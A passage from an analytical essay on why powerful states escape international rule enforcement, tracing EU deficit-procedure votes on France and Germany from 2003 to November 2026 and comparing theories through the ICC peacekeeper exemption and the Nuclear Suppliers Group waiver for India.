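Italy and Portugal had more influence on that result. The Commission expected both to break the limit unless their policies changed, with 2005 deficits of 3.5% in Italy and 3.9% in Portugal. If they had sided with the Commission, the finding of no effective action would have passed with exactly 52 votes and the formal notice with 45. A few weeks earlier, Giulio Tremonti, the Italian finance minister who chaired the meeting, had said that governments should uphold the pact's targets. The American diplomats attributed the reversal to self-interest,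 because Italy could be in Germany's position a year later.

Fear of being disciplined next does not explain every vote. The Netherlands was close to the limit but voted for enforcement, and it turned out to have broken the limit that same year, according to vLex's *Economic forecasts*. DW's *EU Sees Half of Euro Zone Breaking Deficit Rules in 2004* (2004) reported that by April 2004 the Commission thought six of the twelve euro states could exceed 3%, including the Netherlands and Greece. Ireland and Luxembourg had little to fear from the rules but supported the suspension. Gerrit Zalm, the Dutch finance minister, said the "big two" had intimidated some of his colleagues, according to The Independent.

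The formal notice would probably have passed under a reversed two-thirds majority, which the EU adopted for some budget penalties in 2011. Opponents would have needed 40 votes to stop the notice, and they had at most 30. But Belgium and Greece, which voted for the notice, accepted the suspension once the notice had failed. If they had opposed the notice, their ten votes would have been just enough to block it.

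The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, called the result a sensible compromise. Waigel, who had proposed the pact, said he was "outraged" that Germany was disregarding it, according to Davies (2003). The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned of "serious dangers" to the credibility of the rules.

### The judgment of 13 July 2004

The Commission sued the Council in January 2004. It asked the European Court of Justice to annul both the Council's refusal to adopt the Commission's recommendations and the conclusions that ministers had adopted instead. The Court dismissed the first request but granted the second.

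The Court reasoned that the refusal was not a decision it could annul, because the Council can adopt the steps in Article 104 only by the required majority, which it had not reached. The pact's deadlines did not change this, since no rule turned a missed deadline into an implied decision. Ministers could still give notice later, but in practice the procedure could stall until they had the votes.

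The conclusions were different because ministers had decided something. The regulation allowed the Council to suspend a procedure only if the state was complying with a recommendation or a notice. Ministers had instead made the suspension depend on promises that France and Germany had volunteered, and had limited their own freedom to give notice while the two countries kept them.

The ministers had also changed the Council's earlier recommendations, notably by moving the deadline to 2005. They could not do this without a new recommendation from the Commission. Only euro members had voted, but the changes also required a vote of every member state except the accused. The Court held that the Council "cannot break free from the rules" of the treaty or its own regulation, and annulled the suspension and the changed recommendations.

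Each side could therefore find something to welcome in the ruling. The European Commission's *Commission statement on the Court of Justice ruling* (2004) said the judgment confirmed its view of how the two institutions share their powers. Ministers could no longer rewrite a recommendation unless the Commission proposed the change. In DW's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004), the German finance ministry stressed that there was "no automatism" in the procedure and that ministers had room to decide. France said the ruling did not call its budget policy into question, according to *Court Annuls EU Ministers' Deficit Decision* (Barthelemy, 2004), from the French news agency AFP.

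The German ministry was wrong to add that the Court had affirmed the legality of the November decision, since the Court had just annulled it. The Court also did not give ministers a general right to do nothing. It explicitly left open whether the treaty could oblige ministers to give notice to a state that persistently ignored recommendations, and it noted that the Commission could bring a separate action for failure to act. Dutzler and Hable doubt that such an action would have succeeded, because the treaty says only that the Council "may" give notice, and ministers had at least held a vote.

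In practice, Germany and France kept most of what they had won. The day after the judgment, the Commission postponed any new recommendation until the autumn, according to *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King, 2004). In December it concluded that neither state needed a further step for the moment and treated 2005 as the deadline for both.

### The 2005 reform

EU leaders agreed on a revised pact in March 2005, and the Council amended both regulations that June. The limits of 3% and 60% stayed, but the new rules gave states more ways to justify a breach and more time to correct it.

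Under the old regulation, a recession normally excused a deficit above 3% only if output fell by at least 2% in a year, although ministers could accept a smaller fall. After the reform, any year of negative growth or a long period of very weak growth could excuse the deficit, provided it was temporary and stayed close to 3%. Ministers also had to consider other factors, such as public investment, economic reforms and the costs of European unification. Germany wanted the last of these included because it was still paying for its own reunification. A state now had six months instead of four to take effective action, and the full procedure leading to sanctions grew from ten months to sixteen.

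The reform also let the Council repeat a step and set a later deadline, without moving closer to sanctions, if a state had taken the recommended action but the economy then worsened unexpectedly. Germany had asked for much the same treatment in 2003, but now the Commission had to propose the change first, as the Court required.

Many economists had wanted looser rules for reasons unrelated to France and Germany. A euro state can't cut its own interest rates in a slump, so its budget is its main remaining tool, and a fixed deficit limit may force it to raise taxes or cut spending when the economy is weakest. Project Syndicate's *Fixing Europe's Stability Pact* called the pact "too crude and technocratic" for this reason. Commission president Romano Prodi had called it "stupid" in October 2002, more than a year before the suspension.

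Critics object that governments changed the rules while the two largest offenders were still breaking them. The European Central Bank said at the time that it was seriously concerned about the changes. *Why do bigger countries have more problems* reports that larger euro states had more trouble with the limits than smaller ones, so looser rules were likely to help the larger states most. Portugal had already made its cuts under the stricter rules.

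The economic case for the reform is good, especially for a country like Germany that had made cuts and then seen its growth disappear. It is weaker for France, which according to the Commission had not taken effective action. It also does not explain why governments kept a voting rule that let a group of states with deficits of their own block a penalty.

In March 2006 the Council issued Germany the formal notice it had declined to issue in 2003, with a new deadline of 2007. Both countries then brought their deficits below 3%, and the Council closed the two cases in 2007 without fining either.

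## 1993–2011: Explanations of why powerful states are let off

France broke a clear numerical deficit limit in 2003 that it had the means to meet, yet ministers did not penalize it. By then, scholars had been arguing for a decade about why states break international rules and why other states let them. Six of their explanations apply to powerful states, and these differ most on whether penalties matter.

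### Unclear rules or missing penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose and that most apparent breaches have other causes. The treaty's wording may leave room for honest disagreement, critics may judge too early a change that takes years, or a government may lack the money, expertise or control over private firms to do what it promised. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without help.

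Penalties solve none of these problems, so Chayes and Chayes prefer better dispute procedures, financial aid and constant pressure on states to explain themselves in public. They also think a treaty can survive much rule-breaking, as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it by ten miles an hour.

Chayes and Chayes's main example of a powerful offender is the Soviet Union. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on a country's border and face outward, but the Soviets built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km inside theirs. The United States complained for years and linked the radar to later arms agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes say the United States tolerated such breaches to keep a treaty that still stopped both sides from building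 missile defences. They concede that a flagrant breach by a major party could cause a treaty to collapse.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply but explain it differently. They argue that states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign those that require little of them, so states can comply without changing much of what they do. They therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

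They illustrate the point with two states that each charge 100% tariffs. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. Suppose a cheat gains *g* at once and then loses *b* in every period of punishment. If a state values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, a punishment lasting *T* periods deters cheating only when

*g* ≤ *b*(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ).

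As the agreed cuts get deeper, *g* grows faster than *b*, so the punishment has to last longer. With *d* at 0.95, the bracket cannot exceed 19, however long the punishment lasts. In Downs and colleagues' example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

Both sides of this debate use the same evidence on oil tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with poor results. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily check for a tank. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The 1978 rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention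 to work. It also helped that the penalty fell on shipowners, because no government had to punish another.

Downs's later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), examined 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Only ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The agreements that had changed behaviour most tended to have the strongest enforcement provisions, with a correlation of 0.74. This is evidence against the idea that penalties are irrelevant, but it doesn't establish that they caused the change. It also concerns penalties written into agreements, which governments may never use against a powerful state.

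Downs and colleagues suggest that governments write weak penalties because leaders expect that pressure from voters or industries will sometimes make them want to break the rules themselves. American diplomats gave much the same explanation for Italy's vote to spare Germany in 2003.

### Unequal power behind equal votes

The legal scholar Richard Steinberg asked why powerful states accept voting rules that treat all members alike. His article *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), finds that consensus in trade talks hides what he calls invisible weighting. Every member can formally block a deal, but one that depends on the American or European market may not dare to.

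His clearest example is the end of the talks that created the WTO. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their duty to give GATT members their best tariff terms. A country that rejected the new agreements would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Developing countries accepted the whole package, including rules on intellectual property and investment that most of them had long opposed.

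Steinberg thinks powerful states keep the consensus rule for two reasons. It makes the results look more legitimate, especially to the public at home. It also gives weak states a reason to reveal what they would accept, which helps powerful states draft a package that nobody will block. He expected invisible weighting to become harder as trade power spread to more countries.

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that the leading state accepts formal rules that give it less influence than its power would justify. In return, the other members let it bend those rules informally when its vital interests are at stake. They tolerate this because they want the leading state to stay in the institution, and that state limits its interference because too much would drive them away. Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which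 treated borrowers more leniently when they mattered to the United States.

### What it costs to break a rule

An escape clause lets a state set a rule aside openly, usually for a limited time. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that such clauses can keep an agreement in force, provided that using them carries a penalty. In their model, two governments face unpredictable pressure from domestic industries. In each period a government can comply, abandon the agreement, or use the clause, which means accepting a penalty and returning to compliance later. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement.

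The trade record fits the prediction that governments seeking to escape a commitment prefer the way that requires less of them. GATT's main escape clause entitled affected exporters to compensation, and members used it 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970.

Rosendorff and Milner assume two identical states, which is a serious limitation here. If the penalty is retaliation by other members, a large economy can easily withstand losses that would ruin a small one, as Antigua found after winning its gambling case against the United States. A penalty for using an escape clause that is set correctly for an average member may therefore have almost no effect on the largest member.

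Outcasting, Hathaway and Shapiro's term for excluding an offender from the benefits of cooperation, also depends on how much the offender stands to lose and whether the other members keep up the exclusion.

Each of these explanations would be in trouble if the record looked a certain way:

| Explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Chayes and Chayes | Capable states often break clear rules and carry on when challenged |
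| Downs and colleagues | Deep rules hold as well without penalties as with them |
| Steinberg | Weak states regularly use their votes to stop what powerful states want |
| Stone | The leading state bends the rules as often over minor matters as over vital ones |
| Rosendorff and Milner | States use costly escape clauses as often as cheap ones |
| Hathaway and Shapiro | States that lose important benefits go on breaking the rule |

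Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, so only their narrower claim about the causes of breaches can be tested this way. France's deficit is evidence against that claim, though one case cannot show what usually happens.

### American peacekeepers and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined, but the court can try citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory, so Americans serving abroad could be tried there.

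The United States asked the UN Security Council to protect peacekeepers from the court. When other members resisted, it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia on 30 June. It thus threatened UN peacekeeping, which the other members valued, to get an exemption from a court that the UN did not run. The Council kept the Bosnia mission going with short extensions during negotiations, and on 12 July all 15 members voted for resolution 1422.

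The resolution relied on Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets the Council postpone an investigation or prosecution for 12 months and renew the delay. The Council asked the court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers or officials from non-member states for a year over acts in operations that the UN had set up or authorised. It also said it intended to renew the exemption every July for as long as necessary. Canada and other supporters of the court objected that Article 16 was meant for particular cases, and that the Council was using it to shield a whole class of people in advance.

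The Council renewed the exemption in June 2003, but France, Germany and Syria abstained. In May 2004 the United States proposed another renewal, a few weeks after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, publicly urged the Council to refuse. The United States offered to make this renewal the last, but still could not get the nine votes it needed. It withdrew the proposal on 23 June, and the exemption lapsed a week later.

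The United States could not use its veto to save the renewal, because a veto can only block a resolution. Seven abstentions among the 15 members were enough to defeat it, so opponents did not have to vote no and no government had to take the blame alone.

The United States had threatened to reconsider its role in peacekeeping. In the end, it withdrew nine people from two UN missions and did not go back to vetoing missions over the court.

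The United States also used Article 98 of the Rome Statute to protect its citizens. The article bars the International Criminal Court from asking a state to hand over a suspect if doing so would break certain agreements with the suspect's own country. From August 2002 the United States asked governments one by one to promise not to surrender Americans to the court. Congress added pressure with the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which cut off military aid to members of the court that did not sign. The act exempted NATO members and other major allies, and the president could waive the cutoff for any other country.

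About 100 governments had signed by 2005. Many of the others were court members that gave up American aid rather than sign. Judith Kelley found in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) that governments were more likely to refuse if they valued the court and had a strong record on the rule of law. The aid cuts also hurt the United States, whose military commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American armed forces. Congress lifted the restrictions on military training in 2006 and repealed the remaining ban on military aid in 2008.

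Stone's account explains the 2002 exemption fairly well, since the other members gave way to keep the leading state involved in peacekeeping. But the United States used a formal public vote instead of quiet influence, and it is doubtful that a vital interest was at stake, since few Americans served in UN-run missions. Steinberg's account also fits the unanimous vote of 2002, but it is less able to explain why the United States lost the exemption in 2004, when it was no weaker. Chayes and Chayes explain that loss better, because the United States had to justify the exemption every year and could no longer do so after Abu Ghraib.

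Unexpectedly, the state that wanted the exemption was the one that used outcasting, withholding benefits from the states that upheld the rule. Exclusion favors whoever has the most to withhold, so a powerful state can use it to undermine the law as easily as others can use it to enforce the law.

### The waiver for India

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for trade in nuclear materials. The group decides by consensus and has no enforcement body, so each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws.

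In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if those countries put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not open its weapons facilities, so it could not buy on the normal terms.

The United States wanted India as a strategic partner and offered in July 2005 to seek an exception for it. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, on the civilian list. By August 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency had approved an inspection agreement, and the remaining international step was approval by the suppliers' group, which then had 45 members.

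The group failed to agree at its first meeting that month. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted the waiver to stop trade if India tested another weapon, ban sales of technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and require regular reviews. Any one of them could have blocked it. Senior American officials lobbied their governments, and on 5 September India's foreign minister repeated a promise not to test. The last opponents gave way the next day. The final text requires members to consult if problems arise, but does not end trade automatically if India tests.

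This case is the best support for invisible weighting. Six small and medium-sized countries each held a veto, and none used it. The contrast with 2004 suggests that a veto can be harder to use than an abstention. In the Security Council, a government could help defeat the United States by abstaining along with six others. In the suppliers' group, each of the last few opponents would have had to say no openly and then answer to both Washington and New Delhi.

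The case weakens Hathaway and Shapiro's argument but does not refute it. Suppliers had restricted India's nuclear trade for more than 30 years, and by 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. India kept its weapons anyway. However, the suppliers could offer to end the exclusion in exchange for inspections at India's civilian reactors. The exclusion ended because the most powerful supplier no longer wanted to maintain it.

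Chayes and Chayes's account explains less about India, since nobody misunderstood the 1992 rule and the suppliers were able to follow it. The waiver also lacks the features that Rosendorff and Milner say make an escape clause work. India made its main concessions at the start and makes no new ones each time it buys fuel, and the waiver has no end date.

### Price or decay

These theories differ on what an exemption does to the rule. Chayes and Chayes accept some tolerance as necessary to keep a powerful state inside an arrangement that still restrains it, and Stone's bargain rests on the same idea. Downs and colleagues argue that an agreement holds only as long as states expect to lose by cheating. If they see a powerful state get away with cheating, they may expect to get away with it too.

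Supporters of the India waiver could say that it brought India closer to the rules. India accepted inspections at more reactors and tightened its export controls, and it has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, backed the deal for this reason.

Critics replied that other countries had given up nuclear weapons in return for this trade, while India got it and kept its weapons. Imported fuel for the civilian reactors also left India more of its own uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and the United States refused. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which it said an older contract allowed. Other suppliers doubted this claim but did not stop the project. China might have gone ahead without the Indian precedent, but it made it harder for the United States to object. The weakening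 of the rules has had limits. In 2011 the suppliers tightened their rules on enrichment technology in a way that excluded India again, and in 2016 China blocked India's bid to join the group.

Resolution 1422 is weaker evidence that such exemptions are necessary. UN peacekeeping carried on almost unchanged after the Council stopped granting the exemption, though the United States kept seeking exemptions by other means. In 2005 it let the Council refer atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the International Criminal Court only after members had added a clause shielding peacekeepers sent by countries that had not joined the court. The concessions of 2002 and 2003 also failed to win US support for the court, and the United States imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again in 2025.

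On this evidence, an exemption does less damage if it expires unless other states vote to renew it, because the powerful state then has to keep persuading them. The India waiver stays in force unless the suppliers agree by consensus to withdraw it, so a single member that sells to India could preserve it. If resolution 1422 had continued until the Council voted to end it, the United States could similarly have kept its exemption indefinitely by using its veto.

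## 2011–2026: EU budget penalties that stand unless a majority rejects them

In 2011 the European Union partly copied the WTO's method to enforce its own budget rules. A fine for an excessive deficit would now take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it. The euro states had lent Greece money after it lost access to the bond markets in 2010, so they wanted penalties that would be harder to stop than the ones France and Germany had avoided in 2003. By December 2026 no state had paid a fine and ministers had never needed to reject one, because the Commission, which has to propose fines, had never asked a state to pay.

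### The votes that changed and the votes that stayed

In September 2010 the Commission proposed six laws, later known as the six-pack. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Economic governance* (2010), the Commission would recommend a penalty at successive steps of the deficit procedure, and ministers would have ten days to reject it by qualified majority. They could reduce a penalty only by unanimous vote or if the Commission suggested it.

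Germany wanted largely automatic penalties, but France wanted ministers to stay in control. Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy agreed on a weaker version at Deauville in October 2010, and the European Parliament restored some of the automatic effect in the negotiations that followed. In November 2011 the Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011*, under which penalties stand unless a majority in the Council rejects them.

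The regulation created three penalties for euro states, each worth 0.2% of the previous year's GDP. A state that ignored a warning before its deficit became excessive had to lodge an interest-bearing deposit. A state with an excessive deficit could be required to lodge a deposit that earned no interest, and it faced a fine if it then failed to act on the Council's recommendation. In each case, the Council first made a finding against the state, and the Commission then had 20 days to recommend the penalty.

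That first finding still needs a positive vote. So do the heavier sanctions in the EU treaty itself, which a regulation cannot amend.

| Step | Legal basis | Vote | If ministers cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an excessive deficit | Treaty, Article 126(6) | Positive | No procedure |
| Require a deposit without interest | Regulation, Article 5 | Reversed | The state pays |
| Find that the state took no effective action | Treaty, Article 126(8) | Positive | No fine |
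| Impose a fine for that failure | Regulation, Article 6 | Reversed | The state pays |
| Give formal notice | Treaty, Article 126(9) | Positive | The procedure stalls |
| Impose heavier sanctions for ignoring the notice | Treaty, Article 126(11) | Positive | No sanction |
| Fine a state for false statistics | Regulation, Article 8 | Positive | No fine |

Both measures that failed in 2003, the finding of no effective action and the formal notice, are among those in the table that need a majority in favor. The 2011 regulation alone would not have been enough to get either adopted.

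Unlike the 2010 proposal, the final text also lets ministers amend the Commission's recommended penalty by qualified majority. Amending a penalty takes as many votes as rejecting it, but is easier to defend in public, since ministers can cut a fine to a token sum and still say they punished the offender.

The euro states tried to extend reversed voting to every vote in a deficit case through a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact, which 25 governments signed in March 2012. In Article 7, the euro states promise to support the Commission's proposals against a member that has broken the deficit limit, unless a qualified majority of them, not counting the accused state, is opposed. If they all keep the promise, even a proposal that formally needs a qualified majority in favour will pass unless a qualified majority opposes it.

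But Article 7 is only a promise about how to vote, and it does not cover cases about excessive debt. The compact's court procedure applies to a different duty, writing balanced-budget rules into national law, so a minister who breaks the voting promise risks little more than embarrassment.

### The allies that France or Germany would need

Bulgaria became the 21st euro state on 1 January 2026. When one euro state is accused, the other 20 vote, and a qualified majority is 11 states with at least 65% of the 20 states' combined population. Opponents can block a measure if they include at least three states and represent more than 35% of that population. Under the treaty, two very large states cannot block on their own. Ten states of any size can also block, since only ten would remain in favour.

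Germany had about 84 million people in January 2025, France 69 million, Italy 59 million, Spain 49 million and the Netherlands 18 million, according to Eurostat. The euro area, including Bulgaria, has about 358 million.

| Accused | Population of the other 20 | To stop a measure under a positive vote | To stop a penalty under the reversed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 289 million | Three states with over 101 million people, such as Italy, Spain and Malta | Eleven states with at least 188 million, such as Germany, Italy, Spain and any eight others |
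| Germany | 274 million | Three states with over 96 million people, such as France, Italy and Malta | Eleven states with at least 178 million, such as France, Italy, Spain and any eight others |

If a majority had to approve each penalty, France or Germany would escape one whenever any two of the other three large states and one more state withheld support. Because a penalty now stands unless a majority rejects it, France would need the votes of nearly every other euro state if Germany refused to help. Germany, the Netherlands and Austria together have 38% of the relevant population, enough to keep a penalty on France in force even if all the others wanted to lift it.

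The reversed vote also makes it harder for governments that fear being fined next to protect another state. Besides France, six euro states have open deficit procedures: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, Italy and Slovakia. Together they have about 34% of the population counted in a vote on France. If Greece or Portugal joined them, they could block a finding against France. To overturn a fine, the six would need five more states, and the whole group would need almost twice the six states' combined population.

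This makes a fine under the reversed voting rule very hard to block once the procedure reaches that stage, but a powerful state can escape much more easily one step earlier, when ministers decide whether it failed to act.

### Whether a regulation can reverse a treaty vote

Some lawyers doubt that the EU could lawfully change the vote in this way. Rainer Palmstorfer argued in *The Reverse Majority Voting under the "Six Pack"* (2014) that the treaties provide no basis for it. Under the treaties, the Council normally needs a qualified majority to act. A regulation that lets a measure pass with minority support moves power from the Council to the Commission without a treaty change, which every state would have to ratify.

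The regulation's preamble gives some support to this objection, because it states that the Council's role in decisions on sanctions should be limited.

Defenders reply that the fines are additional to those in the treaty and leave the treaty's voting rules unchanged. Article 136 of the treaty allows the euro states to adopt stricter measures among themselves, and the Parliament and the Council passed the regulation by the ordinary legislative procedure. The Council formally takes the decision and can still reject or amend it. The voting method also had a precedent. Since 2004, the Commission's proposals for anti-dumping duties had taken effect unless a simple majority of the Council rejected them within a month.

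The reply is stronger on the first point than on the second. A Council that has ten days to gather eleven governments to block a fine has much less control than one that must approve the fine. But under some readings of the treaties, the EU could have let the Commission fine states directly, and a reversed vote takes less power from ministers than that would. The Court of Justice has not had to settle the matter because no state has paid a fine that it could challenge on this ground.

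The Fiscal Compact avoids the problem by leaving the formal voting rule unchanged. Governments can agree in advance how they will vote, although critics could say that this only moves the evasion outside EU law.

### Leniency before the vote

The Council found in June 2013 that Belgium had not taken effective action, and gave it formal notice. The Commission did not seek a fine, because the new penalties applied only to recommendations made after the regulation took effect, and Belgium had failed to follow an earlier one.

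France was a harder test of the rules. It had been under a deficit procedure since 2009 and in 2013 received two more years to correct its deficit. In March 2015 the Council, on the Commission's recommendation, extended the deadline again, to 2017. A fine of 0.2% of GDP would have cost France more than €4 billion. But a new deadline restarts the process, so it never reached a finding of failure or the reversed vote.

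In May 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told the French Senate's television channel that the Commission had given France so much leeway "because it is France". Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the Dutch minister who chaired the meetings of euro finance ministers, said that such remarks damaged the Commission's credibility. Juncker's remark in effect confirmed what smaller states suspected, but it does not prove that France's size was the only reason, since France had weak growth at the time and smaller states had also received extensions.

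Spain and Portugal came closer to a fine that summer. Spain's 2015 deficit was about 5% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal's was 4.4%, though it was supposed to fall below 3% that year. On 12 July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action. This finding required a positive vote, which had failed in the French and German cases in 2003. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend fines, which at 0.2% of GDP would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

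Spain and Portugal both used a provision that lets an accused state submit a reasoned request within ten days. The Commission accepted their arguments about economic conditions and past reforms, and on 27 July it recommended cancelling the fines. The Council set both fines at zero in August. Spain received two more years, and Portugal had until the end of 2016.

Ministers had already voted against both states, so the decision to spare them a fine was the Commission's. That decision was difficult to reverse because governments that still wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend the Commission's recommendation, the same majority needed to stop a fine.

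Portugal escaped a penalty along with Spain, so size does not explain this outcome well. The timing probably mattered. Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier, Spain had held two elections in six months without forming a government, and Portugal had only recently left its rescue programme.

States have paid fines under the 2011 regulation only for false statistics. Spain paid about €19 million in 2015 over unreported spending in the Valencia region, and Austria paid about €27 million in 2018 over accounts in Salzburg. Article 8, which covers these fines, has no reversed vote, so ministers had to approve them by a positive vote. They did so because the offences were in the past and nobody could blame them on the economy, and because the sums were small.

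Italy is the best evidence that the procedure can still influence a large state. In October 2018 the Commission rejected Italy's draft budget, and in November it said a procedure over Italy's debt was warranted. Italy cut its planned 2019 deficit from 2.4% to about 2% of GDP, and the Commission held off. The Commission threatened a procedure again in June 2019 but dropped the threat in July, after Italy found about €7.6 billion in savings and extra revenue. Italy was also paying much higher interest on its bonds during the dispute, so the main pressure probably wasn't the threat of a fine, which was still several votes away.

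### A proposer with reasons to hesitate

Before 2011, the Commission could propose a penalty and let ministers take the blame for blocking it. After 2011, its recommendation would nearly always stand, so a commissioner who recommended fining France would in effect be imposing the fine. But the Commission still needs the French government's cooperation in all its other work.

Governments nominate the commissioners, and the Commission's president needs the support of most national leaders to take office. The Commission also drafts EU laws and negotiates the EU's long-term budget with the same governments whose deficits it judges. Juncker openly described his Commission as political.

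In *Avoiding the Inappropriate* (2021), Martin Sacher argues that the Commission had the power to bring about fines after 2011 but held back because it regarded them as inappropriate. A fine takes money from a government that is already short of it, and can seem to punish voters for an earlier government's decisions. On this view, the Commission is reluctant to fine small states as well as large ones, which fits the case of Portugal.

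In *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), Baerg and Hallerberg compared the Commission's assessments of national budgets with the versions that ministers adopted in the Council. They found that the Council weakened the criticism more for powerful states and for states with more Eurosceptic publics. Reversed voting makes it harder for ministers to weaken a fine, but a Commission that expects ministers to rewrite its assessments has a reason to soften those assessments itself.

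Paul Dermine and Martin Larch attribute the problem to the lack of a neutral advocate who would press for the rules regardless of which government had broken them. The Commission cannot easily do this while negotiating with that government. The European Fiscal Board, an independent panel that advises the Commission, complained in 2019 that budget surveillance had become too much of a bilateral matter between the Commission and each state.

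An independent body could make the first finding instead, which would remove some of the pressure. But the treaty reserves recommendations in the deficit procedure to the Commission, so the body's opinion would be advisory unless every state agreed to amend the treaty. Its members would also have to judge questions that are partly political, such as whether a government facing a recession should cut pensions. The Commission's discretion has advantages in such cases, but it also means that a powerful state only needs to persuade one institution.

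### Smaller fines and an allowance for defence

The EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024 but kept the limits on deficits and debt. Each state now agrees with the Council on a path for its net spending over several years. Net spending is broadly government spending excluding interest payments and some other items, adjusted for tax changes. The Commission judges a state mostly by how fast this spending grows.

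The reform also reduced the fines, on the theory that ministers and commissioners would be more willing to impose small ones. In October 2025 the Commission proposed to bring the 2011 regulation into line with the reform, according to the European Parliament's *Alignment with the EU economic governance framework and further simplification* (2025). The fine for failing to take effective action would fall from a single payment of 0.2% of GDP to at most 0.02%, repeated every six months until the state acted.

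The Council of the EU's *Version of a 4 column table for Trilogue on 6 May 2026* (2026) compares the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the governments. All three wanted to abolish both deposits and keep the rule that the fine stands unless a majority rejects it, so the fine would be the only one of the three original penalties left. Governments also wanted to stop the fines whenever a procedure was on hold.

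Germany's GDP is about €4.5 trillion, so a fine of 0.2% would be around €9 billion, and one of 0.02% around €900 million. The Commission could propose the smaller fine with less fear of a crisis. It could also go lower, because 0.02% is a maximum, whereas the old rule set a fixed amount and the Commission had to justify any reduction.

A second rule change matters more to Germany. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU let states activate a national escape clause for defence. *Aufrüstung rettet Haushalt* (2026), an article in the Berliner Zeitung, puts the allowance at up to 1.5% of GDP. Nineteen states have activated the clause, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* (2026). The clause is open to all members and has a clear purpose, but unlike the clauses Rosendorff and Milner recommend, it carries no penalty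 for use.

### Germany and France in November 2026

The Commission's autumn review of national budgets, published on 24 November 2026, forecast a German deficit of 4.1% of GDP for that year. The defence allowance reduced the deficit counted under the rules to 3.3%, still above the limit. The Commission nevertheless decided not to open a procedure and to look at Germany again in the spring.

According to the Italian newspaper Libero Quotidiano, the Commission conceded that defence spending did not explain all of the overrun. It argued that the unexplained part was small and the 2026 forecast very uncertain, so a procedure based on forecasts was not yet justified. A senior official added that German deficits often turn out lower than planned because public investment takes longer than expected. Higher energy prices might also increase tax revenue. The official denied any link to the negotiations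 over the EU's next long-term budget.

The point about German forecasts has some support. In November 2025 the Commission expected Germany's deficit to exceed 3% that year, and the overrun was attributed entirely to military spending, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to boost economic competitiveness through European Semester budgetary process* (2025). The deficit that year was 2.9%, according to *DAX und Bundesanleihen* (2026), an article on a German investor site.

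The argument against relying on forecasts is weaker, because the Commission had relied on them against Bulgaria a few months earlier. In June it named five states that had exceeded or planned to exceed 3% in 2025 or 2026, but proposed a procedure only for Bulgaria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria's budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny* (2026). The Council opened the procedure on 10 July. According to *EU launches deficit crackdown on Bulgaria over forecast breaches through 2027* (2026), also in The Brussels Times, the Council based its decision on a forecast 2026 deficit of 4.1%, the same figure as Germany's in November.

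| | Bulgaria, July 2026 | Germany, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast deficit for 2026 | 4.1% of GDP | 4.1% of GDP |
| After the defence allowance | Still above 3% | 3.3% |
| Forecast for 2027 | Above 3% | 4.4% |
| Outcome | Procedure opened | Decision put off until spring |

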